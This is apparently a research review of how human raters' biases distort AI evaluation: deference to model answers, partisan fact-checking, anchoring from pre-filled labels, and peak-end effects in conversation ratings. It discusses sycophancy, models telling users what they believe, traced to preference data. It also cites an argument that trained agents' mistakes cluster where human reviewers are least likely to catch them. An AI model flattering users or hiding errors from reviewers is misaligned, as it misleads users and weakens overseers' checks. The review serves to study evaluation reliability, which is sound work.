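The planned test of whether the arguments improved people's accuracy found no significant benefit. People without the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003), so they would have done better to copy its first answer every time. People with the arguments did not differ reliably from the model. Average confidence in the model's answer rose less with the arguments (1.07 log-odds) than without them (1.60).

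An unplanned analysis found that the arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones a checker needs to catch. Jain and colleagues tested a related idea by showing raters two fact-checking reports that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters were no longer misled when the fact-checker was wrong, but they also didn't benefit when it was right, possibly because they ignored both reports.

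The model's original answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In 40, people either caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. Both kinds of success depended on the model being inconsistent. A model that made the same mistake every time, with a coherent explanation, would have given these people far fewer clues.

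### When the model is wrong less often

An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. It reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found signs of a simpler strategy, at least for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they did not consult the model at all. A repeat of the study with a stronger model had produced the same pattern, with an average of 3.6 messages for correct answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

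This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions and copies a model that is right on 75% of the others. That person will score 82.5%, beating the model without checking any of its claims. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same strategy beats it by only 0.3 percentage points.

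The transcripts don't prove that this happened. Hard questions would produce both long conversations and wrong answers whatever strategy people used. The pattern also did not appear on the study's other test, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants could hardly have known those answers already, yet they still did better with the model than the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues have a plausible explanation for one of Bowman's two results, but the other still suggests that people can improve on a model's answers by questioning it.

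The models in both of Recchia's experiments date from 2023, and raters today mostly check much stronger ones. Raters have better reason to defer to a stronger model, so its remaining errors are harder to catch. A rater should reject an answer from a model that is right 75% of the time only if the evidence favours "wrong" by more than 3 to 1. For a model that is right 95% of the time the threshold is 19 to 1, and at 99% it is 99 to 1. A quick web search on an unfamiliar point of surgery will rarely produce evidence that strong.

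The errors may also be harder to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes of AI agents that do safety research will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice, because training would remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the rest. The argument should also apply to any other model trained on human approval.

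How much deference distorts a benchmark depends on how raters' verdicts are turned into a score. If raters produce the answer key by deferring to a model that is nearly always right, the key will be nearly correct, but its errors will match the model's, so that model will score too well against it. If raters instead mark each model's answers right or wrong, deference shrinks the differences between models. Judging by the figures from the GPT-3.5 experiment, people accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and up to 62.5% of its wrong ones. Raters like these would give a model that is right 75% of the time a score of about 77% and one that is right 95% of the time a score of about 81%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy would shrink to about 4 points.

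### When the belief is the rater's own

In all of these experiments, the belief came from a model. Raters also have their own beliefs, and most of the evidence about those comes from fact-checking, where researchers can compare ordinary people's labels with professionals' labels. Developers use such labels to train and test systems that detect misinformation.

In *Crowdsourcing truthfulness* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2020), raters tended to trust content that matched their political beliefs, even when experts had marked it as false. In *Data Bias Management*, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023) report that Republican voters rated Republican politicians' statements as more truthful than Democratic voters did, at every level of actual truthfulness, and that the reverse was true of Democratic politicians' statements. They attribute biases like this one largely to confirmation bias.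 *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) summarizes two earlier studies as finding that raters are more tolerant of their own party.

Other results are less clear. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had about 600 Americans judge 120 statements by US politicians and 60 by Australian ones, using a search engine that hid the professional verdicts. The party that raters identified with made no significant difference to how well they told true statements from false ones, but liberals did significantly better than conservatives, and opponents of a wall on the Mexican border did significantly better than its supporters. This measure can miss favouritism, because a rater who adds half a point to everything their own party says, true or false, can still separate true statements from false ones well.

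Draws, La Barbera and colleagues looked for favouritism more directly in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*. They first explored existing judgements by 200 people and found that raters generally overestimated truthfulness, with a slight trend towards overrating statements that matched their politics even more. Confirmation bias would explain that trend, but liking the speaker would explain it equally well. The team then collected new data to test the hypotheses from this exploration. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports what appears to be the test of the hypothesis about political match, and it found no sign that the error in a rating depended on whether the rater and the statement were on the same political side.

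Such errors may not come from party loyalty. In the same data, raters overestimated statements from the Australian Labor Party by 0.51 on average, on a scale where the largest possible error was 2, and those from the Liberal Party by only 0.08. Most of the raters were probably unfamiliar with these parties, so the gap is more likely to reflect the particular statements than anyone's allegiance.

The studies suggest that raters sometimes favour their own side, but not consistently, and the one test of an earlier hunch on new data did not find this bias. Where the bias exists, the mix of raters affects the average ratings. In Roitero's study, 47% of participants leaned Democratic and 22.5% preferred the Republicans. If each group overrated its own party's statements by 0.3 points and nobody else did, Democratic statements would gain 0.14 points on average and Republican ones 0.07. If the groups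 were the same size, the gains would be equal. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, found that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched those of professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals matched one another. The groups had read only the headline and opening of each article, whereas the professionals had researched it.

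### Answers that agree with the person asking

Balancing a panel works because both sides judge the same statements. It doesn't help when a model adapts its answer to whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues traced part of this behavior to human preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's stated views. When a rater chooses between two answers, confirmation bias would make them find the one that agrees with them more convincing and check it less.

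The problem has persisted despite several years of attempts to fix it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and still found sycophancy, along with biases related to length and overconfidence. This is only indirect evidence about raters, because a reward model can learn a bias that its raters did not have. For example, users are often right in ordinary questions, so agreement and accuracy are correlated in the data, and a reward model could learn to reward agreement even if raters were rewarding accuracy.

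Under the reward-model formula, a small bonus for agreement can make a worse answer win more than half the time. If agreeing with the user adds 0.3 to an answer's score, it will win about 57% of comparisons against an equally good answer that disagrees. It will still win about 52% if it is worse by 0.2. People may actually like agreement, so those votes are errors only if someone reads the ranking as a measure of which model is more often right.

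On Arena, voters write their own questions, so they can reveal their opinions before they see either answer. A conservative and a liberal could make opposite claims to the same model and both vote for it because it agreed with them. Their biases would then both favor that model, whereas the biases of a balanced fact-checking panel cancel out.

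## What happens when raters see a suggested label or score first?

For much of the labelling behind benchmarks, a program fills in the labels first and people correct the ones they think are wrong. They tend to leave some labels in place that they would not have chosen themselves. If the labels then become the answer key for the program that suggested them, every mistake that nobody corrected counts as a right answer. Two experiments measured this effect and found large gains in the program's score. Several other studies found that suggestions saved time without lowering the quality of the labels, but most of them did not check how the program would score against those labels.

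Two biases can lead raters to keep a suggested label. Anchoring occurs when a first value or label pulls the next judgement towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 for numerical estimates, and it can occur even when the first number carries no information. Automation bias, unlike anchoring, depends on the suggestion coming from a machine. In a labelling job, both usually push the rater towards the suggestion, and most experiments can't separate their effects.

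Showing raters a suggested label first is called pre-annotation, and the practice is older than language models. The Penn Treebank project, which built a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, reported in 1993 that correcting a program's labels was faster than labelling from scratch and gave more consistent and better results. Language models have since made suggestions available for almost any task. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling system, notes that people increasingly validate or correct a model's labels instead of producing their own. For the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models marked answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect, and annotators could consult those verdicts when choosing between the answers. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses models to help repair two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas.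 A model judges whether each formula is right and proposes a replacement if it isn't, and people concentrate on the items most likely to contain errors.

### One set of sentences, three answer keys

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made three gold standards for the same 360 sentences and scored the same two parsers against each. A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. For every word, it picks the word it depends on and names the relation between them. In "she reads books", "she" depends on "reads" as its subject, and "books" depends on "reads" as its object. The score is the percentage of words for which the parser gets both the link and the relation right.

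The sentences came from essays by learners of English. Five MIT students labelled them, all with two months of training and long experience with similar essays. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and a second corrected them. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The tasks were assigned at random, and the students making corrections didn't know whether the labels came from a person or a program.

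| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score | Turbo minus RBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels made by people | 82.29 | 82.05 | 0.24 |
| Labels corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 | 4.30 |
| Labels corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 | −3.45 |

The parsers are practically tied when scored against the labels made by people. Turbo wins by 4.30 points when the labels are corrected versions of its own output, and loses by 3.45 when they are corrected versions of RBG's. The parsers' output is the same in every row. A researcher who had only one of the corrected sets of labels would have reported a clear win for the parser whose output it was based on.

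Each parser also scored higher on the key made from its rival's output than on the one made by people, by 2.47 points on average. The parsers make some of the same choices, so when a reviewer leaves one of these unchanged, both score higher. A parser gained another 3.88 points on average when the labels had started as its own output. In the additive model, the shared gain works like a rater's leniency, and the additional gain is a bias towards one system.

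The shared gain doesn't change which parser ranks highest, but it does affect comparisons between parsers and people. In a separate test on newspaper text, Berzak and colleagues had students label the same sentences independently, with a second student correcting each version. The two versions agreed on 94.17% of the links between words. Two recent parsers had scored 94.26% and 94.61% on text from the same collection, under somewhat different grammatical rules. These scores differ from the human figure by less than half a point, so a couple of points from anchoring could decide whether a parser appears to beat people.

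The higher scores could have meant that the parsers were right and the people wrong. To check this, the fifth student compared the labels wherever the keys disagreed, without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the labels made by people in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The range was 74% to 85% when a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser had made, and 52% to 58% when both parsers had made the same choice and the people had made a different one.

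Some of the shared gain was therefore probably deserved, because the choices reviewers kept were about as good as the ones people made from scratch. The gain specific to one parser came largely from its mistakes. Two people had worked on each sentence in the human key and only one on each sentence in the others, so the extra attention may explain part of the human key's better quality. The human key was also subject to anchoring, since the second student began with the first student's draft and changed the labels of only about 5% of words, but a person's draft gives neither parser an advantage.

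### How uncorrected mistakes become points

Suppose a model labels 80% of items correctly, and reviewers fix 60% of its mistakes without spoiling any correct labels. The resulting key is 92% correct. Measured against it, the model scores

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.88,

because the mistakes that survived now count as right answers. A second model that is also right 80% of the time gains a point wherever it made the same surviving mistake and loses one wherever it was right instead. If it shares half of the first model's mistakes and is right on the rest, the gains and losses cancel and it scores 80%. If it shares 70% of them, it scores about 83%. Both models then look better than they are, as both parsers did, but the first still leads by nearly five points.

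The size of the inflation depends on how many mistakes reviewers let through, which varies a lot with the kind of mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures and planted the errors, but told participants that the figures came from an AI. People caught 82% of misprints, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules of the task, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. At these rates, the 80% accurate model in the example would score between 84% and 94%.

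The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many errors the raters missed because of the suggestions. The rules may have been hard to apply even without them. But when raters approve wrong suggestions, they always repeat the model's mistakes, rather than the varied mistakes they could make by misunderstanding a rule on their own.

Some participants seem to have been saving effort or trusting the AI too much. Those who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. Those who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors than sceptics and were less accurate overall. But neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones made a clear difference. If participants had approved suggestions mostly out of laziness or a quick judgement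 about the AI's reliability, at least one of these should have had some effect, although the bonus was small and only the top 10% could win it.

When a model determines which items reviewers check, the corrected answer key can favour that model even if the reviewers catch every mistake they look at. Suppose an old benchmark of 1,000 items has 100 wrong labels, and a model gives the same wrong answer on 30 of those items. If people recheck only the items where the model disagrees with the label, they can correct the other 70 but will never see those 30. The model is then marked correct on all 30, so its score is three percentage points too high. A plan like the one in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* runs this risk if people never check a sample of the items that the model accepted.

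### The same model, two-thirds better

The right label is harder to determine when annotators have to interpret what someone meant. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied the effect of suggested labels in such a task, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the wish to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme entered the gold standard if at least three chose it.

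A control group worked without suggestions, while three other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. One group saw them as a line of text under the excerpt, another saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted options in the answer form. In the control group, 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for an excerpt were chosen by a majority, compared with 81% to 87% in the other groups. The suggestions strongly influenced people whether or not they were told that an AI had made them, so trust in machines is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

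The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. For the theme of health education and support, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The only theme with no gain was discussion of life after the pandemic, where GPT-4 already scored 0.81. When Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, supplied the suggestions, its F1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

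These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how suggestions could affect a comparison between models. GPT-4 led Llama by 0.03 on the control group's labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's own labels as the answer key, with no human review, Llama scored 0.62, so the two models agreed more with each other than with the unaided annotators. If Llama also scored about 0.62 against labels that people had approved from GPT-4's suggestions, GPT-4's lead would grow to 0.17.

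The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to contain. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A health department that wanted to know why people got vaccinated would draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

Annotators didn't work faster with GPT-4's suggestions. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt with suggestions and 54 seconds without, but the assisted groups also had to say how useful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. Assisted annotators reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on questions that checked basic understanding.

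The experiment can't show that the whole increase in F1 is error, because it had no expert key and the unaided annotators agreed with one another only weakly or moderately. Someone choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion might remind them of it. But the higher score isn't evidence that GPT-4 is good at the task, because the people who wrote the key had read GPT-4's answers first.

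*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar convergence in labels for online comments about the housing market. The same annotators labelled one set of comments unaided and then corrected a model's labels for another. They agreed with each other much more in the second round, and the mix of labels changed. The model's own labels did not shift in a similar way, so differences between the two sets of comments are a less likely explanation. Practice may still explain some of the extra agreement.

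### Studies in which suggestions helped

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, also studied people who corrected a parser, and they recommend the practice. Four annotators labelled the grammar of Czech texts, half of them from scratch and half by correcting the parser's output. Without any other aids, accuracy was not really different: they labelled 95.0% of words correctly when they started from the parser's output and 94.5% from scratch. Across the whole experiment, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Annotators also agreed with each other slightly more when they had the parser's output.

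The answer key for this comparison was reasonably fair. Two people labelled each text from scratch, two corrected the parser's output, and the people who wrote the labelling guidelines settled any disagreements. A parser's mistake could stay in the key only if the people working from scratch made it too or the guideline writers chose it over the correct label.

This is good evidence that suggestions need not make labels less accurate. It is consistent with the earlier parser experiment because the Czech team measured how accurate the annotators were, not how the parser would score against their labels. A parser can score very differently against two equally accurate answer keys. For example, if a parser is right 90% of the time and 5% of a key's labels are wrong, the parser scores 95% when the key's errors are all parser mistakes that reviewers let through, but about 85.5% when they are human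 slips unrelated to the parser's mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot as evidence that errors are more systematic when people correct a machine's labels and more random when they work alone.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest improvement in accuracy. In the study, 21 students sorted German Twitter posts by their attitude to pandemic measures. Unaided students gave the expert label to 71% of the control posts. Students who saw suggestions from a fixed model did so for 91%, and agreement among them was 0.78 on a version of kappa for several raters, compared with 0.48 in the unaided group. A third group saw suggestions from a model that learned from each student's answers as they worked, and these students gave the expert label to 83% of the control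 posts.

The control posts came from the same 200 expert-labelled posts that the researchers had used to develop the model. The fixed model was right on 97% of the control posts, but on only 68% of posts held back from its training. The students would have scored higher on the control posts by accepting every suggestion. Their 91% mainly shows that people do well when they follow nearly perfect advice.

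The students accepted about 72% of the fixed model's suggestions, and this share did not grow as they got used to the model. They often corrected it when it mistook an irrelevant post for a comment on the measures, so they were not following it blindly. But we can't tell from the acceptance rate how many wrong suggestions they accepted. The researchers had to exclude one student, who had accepted almost everything and spent less than a second on each post.

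Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan tested suggestions in a setting much closer to a benchmark. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), professional translators marked the errors in German translations from competing systems, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked likely errors, which the translators could remove, change or add to before scoring.

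The tool cut the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31. But the assisted translations had more than three times as many marked errors, so the time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52. Most of the apparent time saving therefore went into extra detail. That detail can help someone who wants to know what is wrong with a translation, but the tool makes a ranking based on the same number of passages only slightly faster to produce.

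To test for automation bias, the researchers planted errors in some translations and made sure that the tool did not mark them. Translators with the tool marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for those without it. They also accepted 84% of suggestions just before meeting a planted error but 73% just after, so they were clearly reading the text. However, they scored the damaged translation lower than the original less often than unaided translators did, in 76% of cases compared with 86%.

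The planted errors can show whether translators notice what the tool misses, but not whether they keep the tool's marks on text that has no errors. The tool's designers deliberately let it mark too much rather than too little. Average scores were 76.7 with the tool and 81.8 without it. Either the translators noticed more real errors, or all the marks made the translations look worse. The assisted scores for individual passages matched an earlier expert evaluation better than the unaided scores, which supports the first explanation.

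Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a problem with using the method for rankings. The tool, which ran on GPT-4, ranked a GPT-4 translation system first on its own, and so did the translators who used it. This doesn't prove bias, because GPT-4 may have been the best translator, but they treat it as a sign that the method favours systems built on the same model as the tool. They also advise against using the method to evaluate automatic scoring tools.

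*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found little sign of anchoring in a much smaller test. Two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. One might expect strong anchoring on such a subjective task, but results from two people are much weaker evidence than results from Schroeder's 410.

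### Why the results differ

The amount of inflation depends partly on how accurate the suggestions are. A model that is right 97% of the time can gain at most three points from mistakes that people fail to correct, while one that is right 80% of the time can gain up to 20. The Czech parser had been right on about 91% of words in similar text, and the parsers in the MIT experiment matched the human key on about 82%. GPT-4 had much more room to gain on the vaccination themes. Better models should therefore have their scores inflated by fewer points, but even a small inflation could matter because the leading models on a mature benchmark may be less than three points apart.

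Subjective tasks give a reviewer fewer reasons to reject a suggestion. A reviewer can check a misprinted number against the table beside it, but a theme can seem reasonable even if the reviewer would never have thought of it. Reviewers who approve anything reasonable will move the labels towards the model's interpretation without making what they would consider a mistake. This probably explains much of the difference between the results for vaccination themes and Czech grammar, though the two studies also differed in the quality of the suggestions and the training of the annotators.

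Expertise seems to offer only partial protection. The MIT students were well trained, but their labels still moved towards the parsers' output. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), experts who received suggestions also agreed more with the model than experts who did not. After the suggestions stopped, this difference faded in one part of the study but remained in the medical part, so turning suggestions off before raters label the test set may not restore independent judgement.

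Experts reject many of a model's suggestions. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts extracted details of events from news reports. They adopted 60% of the details that a model had found, and the help reduced their extraction time by 25%. An adoption rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because it could reflect good suggestions or weak checking. None of these experiments gave experts and novices the same suggestions, so how much expertise helps is still unknown.

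The most important difference between these studies is whether they used the labels to score the model that suggested them. Berzak's and Schroeder's teams did, and both found a large advantage for that model. The Czech and Twitter studies instead measured annotators' accuracy and consistency. Their results are a good reason to use suggestions when making training data or a collection for linguists to search, where a few extra points of agreement with one parser may do no harm. But a benchmark maker who relied on these results could produce accurate labels cheaply and still favor the model that suggested them.

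People who start with the same suggestions can share the same errors, so high agreement between them doesn't rule out bias. In the Penn Treebank's early tests, annotators agreed on 92.8% of word-class labels when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output, though some of that increase may have come from fewer careless mistakes.

### When the suggestion is a number

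Anchoring also affects raters who give scores. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked 77 crowdworkers to rate the readability and coherence of replies from three simple chatbots, using any numbers they liked. About half the raters also saw a reference reply scored 100 on both qualities.

Among people who rated readability and coherence on the same screen, the average rating was 58.92 without the reference and 72.94 with it. Among people who rated one quality at a time, it was 61.25 without the reference and 69.02 with it. Readability ratings rose more than coherence ratings, by about 18 points compared with about 10 in the first group.

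Raters saw either both the reference reply and its score or neither, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them had the effect. The higher ratings also may not be mistakes. On a scale with no upper limit, one person's 50 may mean the same as another's 80, and a scored reference gives raters a shared sense of what the numbers mean. Raters were usually more consistent when they had the reference. Consistency changed most for coherence when people rated it separately, rising from 0.15 to 0.73 on one measure, although consistency for readability fell slightly in the same setup.

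If the reference pulls every rating the same fraction of the way towards 100, the averages from the first group imply a fraction of about a third:

(72.94 − 58.92) / (100 − 58.92) ≈ 0.34.

A ten-point gap between two chatbots would then shrink to just under seven points, and their order would stay the same. So using a single reference for all systems does little harm to a ranking, but the scores can't be compared with those from a study that used no reference.

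Anchors are more dangerous when they differ between systems. Suppose a rater would give two chatbots 60 each, but first sees that one scored 80 last month and the other scored 40. With the same pull, the new scores would be about 67 and 53. They would partly reproduce last month's ranking, even though the chatbots are now equally good. The SummEval experts were in a milder version of this situation, because they could see one another's scores before their second round.

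Seeing earlier scores can also bias model judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues gave model judges information about earlier attempts and scores along with the material to be judged. On one human-labelled industry dataset, this information prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10.18% of correct judgements to the wrong label the researchers had assigned. A benchmark maker who replaces human reviewers with a second model therefore still needs to hide the first model's verdicts from it.

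## Do the best or worst moment and the ending decide a conversation's rating?

If raters follow the peak-end rule when they score a whole conversation, its most intense moment and its ending will affect the score more than the rest. A model could then win by finishing well even if its other answers were worse. But nearly all the evidence for the rule comes from studies of pain, short films and everyday moods. A few studies of web searches and conversations are more relevant to language models. They provide some evidence that the ending affects ratings, but hardly any that the peak does.

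### Cold water, films and colonoscopies

The best-known demonstration is in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). In the experiment, 32 male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the researchers, without telling them, warmed the water by about a degree, which was still unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 more seconds of discomfort. In a second run, 24 of 37 people also chose the longer trial.

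During each trial, the students used a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it stood at about 8.4 in both trials, and over the extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 on average. The simplest version of the peak-end rule is

remembered value = (peak + end) / 2.

This gives a remembered discomfort of about 8.4 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so students should remember the long trial as milder. The rule also explains most of the exceptions. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly between the trials.

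More than half the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with their choice. Kahneman and colleagues call this duration neglect, and they had already seen it in two other studies. In one, people watched short films, some pleasant and some disgusting, and tripling a film's length had no independent effect on their overall rating. In the other, patients had colonoscopies that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and the length did not significantly affect how bad they later rated the procedure.

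Researchers often describe these results with two terms that *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) traces to a 1997 paper by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin. Experienced utility is how good or bad something feels from moment to moment, and remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been. In a conversation with a chatbot, experienced utility corresponds to how the user finds each turn (a message and its reply) as it happens, and remembered utility corresponds to the single score at the end.

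Raters often judge other people's conversations, and participants in one early experiment had a similar task. They read lists of discomfort ratings that supposedly came from another person, one for every five minutes of an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort. A combination of the peak and final ratings explained 94% of the variation in their judgements. The doctors and nurses at the colonoscopies also judged their patients' discomfort mainly by the worst and final moments.

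These observers had felt no pain themselves, so the extra weight they gave the peak and end can't have come from a distorted memory of it. This weighting can apparently arise when people reduce a sequence to a single judgment. A rater with the full transcript on screen might therefore also give extra weight to a conversation's best or worst moment and its ending, although a transcript is much harder to take in than a list of four numbers.

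The strongest evidence that endings matter comes from *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), a randomised trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than the rest of the procedure. These patients rated the pain of their final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. Afterwards, they rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9. The two groups had reported similar pain before the final minutes, so the milder ending is the likely cause. The effect was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

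### Peak and end, or just the average?

Benchmark makers would normally score a conversation by averaging the ratings of its turns, so the peak-end rule should be compared with a plain average. Some of the classic results fit both. The series 2, 5, 8 has a mean of 5, and adding the 4 lowers it to 4.75, while the peak-end value drops much further, from 8 to 6. Both rules therefore predict that people will find the longer series less unpleasant, but the participants saw a large difference, which favours the peak-end rule.

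The colonoscopy trial also doesn't show whether patients' ratings followed average pain or the average of peak and final pain. In the group with the milder ending, average pain was 0.2 points lower, and the average of peak and final pain was about 0.45 points lower. Patients' overall ratings differed by 0.5 points, which is closer to the second figure, but they varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, a range that includes both figures.

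Among individual patients, average discomfort during the procedure had the strongest correlation with remembered discomfort, at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the final minutes. If the worst moment and the ending were unrelated, their combined correlation would be about 0.55. It would probably be lower if patients with a more painful worst moment also tended to have a more painful ending. The length of the procedure correlated with remembered discomfort at only 0.10.

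Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end value and people's later verdicts. The peak and end therefore account for about a third of the variation in verdicts. They were better predictors than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend over time, but the average of the whole experience did about as well. Duration had practically no effect. Alaybek's doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (2020), had reached the same conclusion with a correlation of 0.57.

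One would expect a tie like this even if people used only one of the two rules, because the peak-end value and the average are usually strongly correlated. Suppose each conversation has six turns, and half the variation in turn scores comes from some conversations being better throughout. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the peak is the best turn, the two measures correlate at about 0.90. A rater who averaged every turn perfectly would then appear to follow the peak-end rule closely, so we can't tell from correlations which rule people use. Experiments that change only the ending are more informative, but they don't test the effect of the peak.

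Results from studies outside the laboratory are mixed. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed more than 131,000 reports of momentary well-being from 1,889 people. When these people later judged the whole period, the peak and end influenced their judgements disproportionately. The effect's size depended on how the researchers worded the question and whether they defined the peak and end as single moments, days or weeks.

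Travel researchers have compared the rules on journeys, which, like conversations, happen in steps and have a goal. Abenoza, Cats and Susilo (2018) asked travellers to rate each leg of a trip and the trip as a whole. For many kinds of trip, rules that counted every leg predicted the overall rating better than rules that used only one or two. Guo, Schwanen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Rules for Aggregating Satisfaction with Activity-travel Episodes*, tested ten rules on the activities and trips of 117 Beijing residents. The plain average explained 17% of the variation in their satisfaction, and the peak-end rule explained 8%. However, the residents rated their satisfaction with life in general, which people have little reason to base on one day's events.

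### Six turns and two winners

Even if raters rely only partly on the peak and end, the winner of a comparison can change. The table below shows a six-turn conversation for each of four models, with the score from 1 to 5 that a careful rater would give each reply.

| Model | Turn scores | Mean | Best turn and end | Worst turn and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.83 | 3.5 | 3 |
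| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.67 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4, 4, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Model A gives five good replies and then a weaker one, while model B gives four mediocre replies and then two excellent ones. A is slightly better on average, but if the peak is the best turn, the peak-end rule gives B 5 points and A only 3.5.

B can win even if the rater follows the peak-end rule only partly. Suppose the final rating is a weighted average of the mean and the peak-end value. A leads by 0.17 on the mean and trails by 1.5 on the peak-end value, so the two models tie when the peak-end value has a weight of about 10%, and B wins at any higher weight. This pair is an extreme case, because all of B's good replies come at the end.

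Overweighting the ending would distort a ranking most if some models regularly finished worse than others. Some evidence suggests that weak endings are common in long conversations. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 378 real conversations about programming. In those with more than four turns, 27% of the failures to follow an instruction came in the last fifth of the conversation and 16% in the first fifth. A model that fails more often late in a long conversation would get a lower rating from someone who overweights the ending than from someone who averages the turns.

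Models C and D show that "peak" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the best moment or the worst. With cold water, every moment is unpleasant, so the most intense one is also the worst. But a conversation can contain both a brilliant reply and a terrible one. C makes one bad mistake in its third turn and is otherwise good, so it ranks second of the four if raters remember the best turn and last if they remember the worst. B beats A under both definitions because its ending is so much better.

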